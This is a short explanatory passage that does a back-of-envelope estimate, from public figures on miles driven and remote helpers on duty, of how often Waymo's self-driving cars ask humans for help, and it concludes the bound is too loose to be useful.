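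A simple estimate of how often Waymo's cars request help, based on public data, is too loose to be useful. The cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. If the 70 or so helpers on duty worked without pause and took 30 seconds per answer, they could answer about 1.4 million requests a week, or one every three miles. The true number could be a hundred times smaller and still be consistent with the public data.
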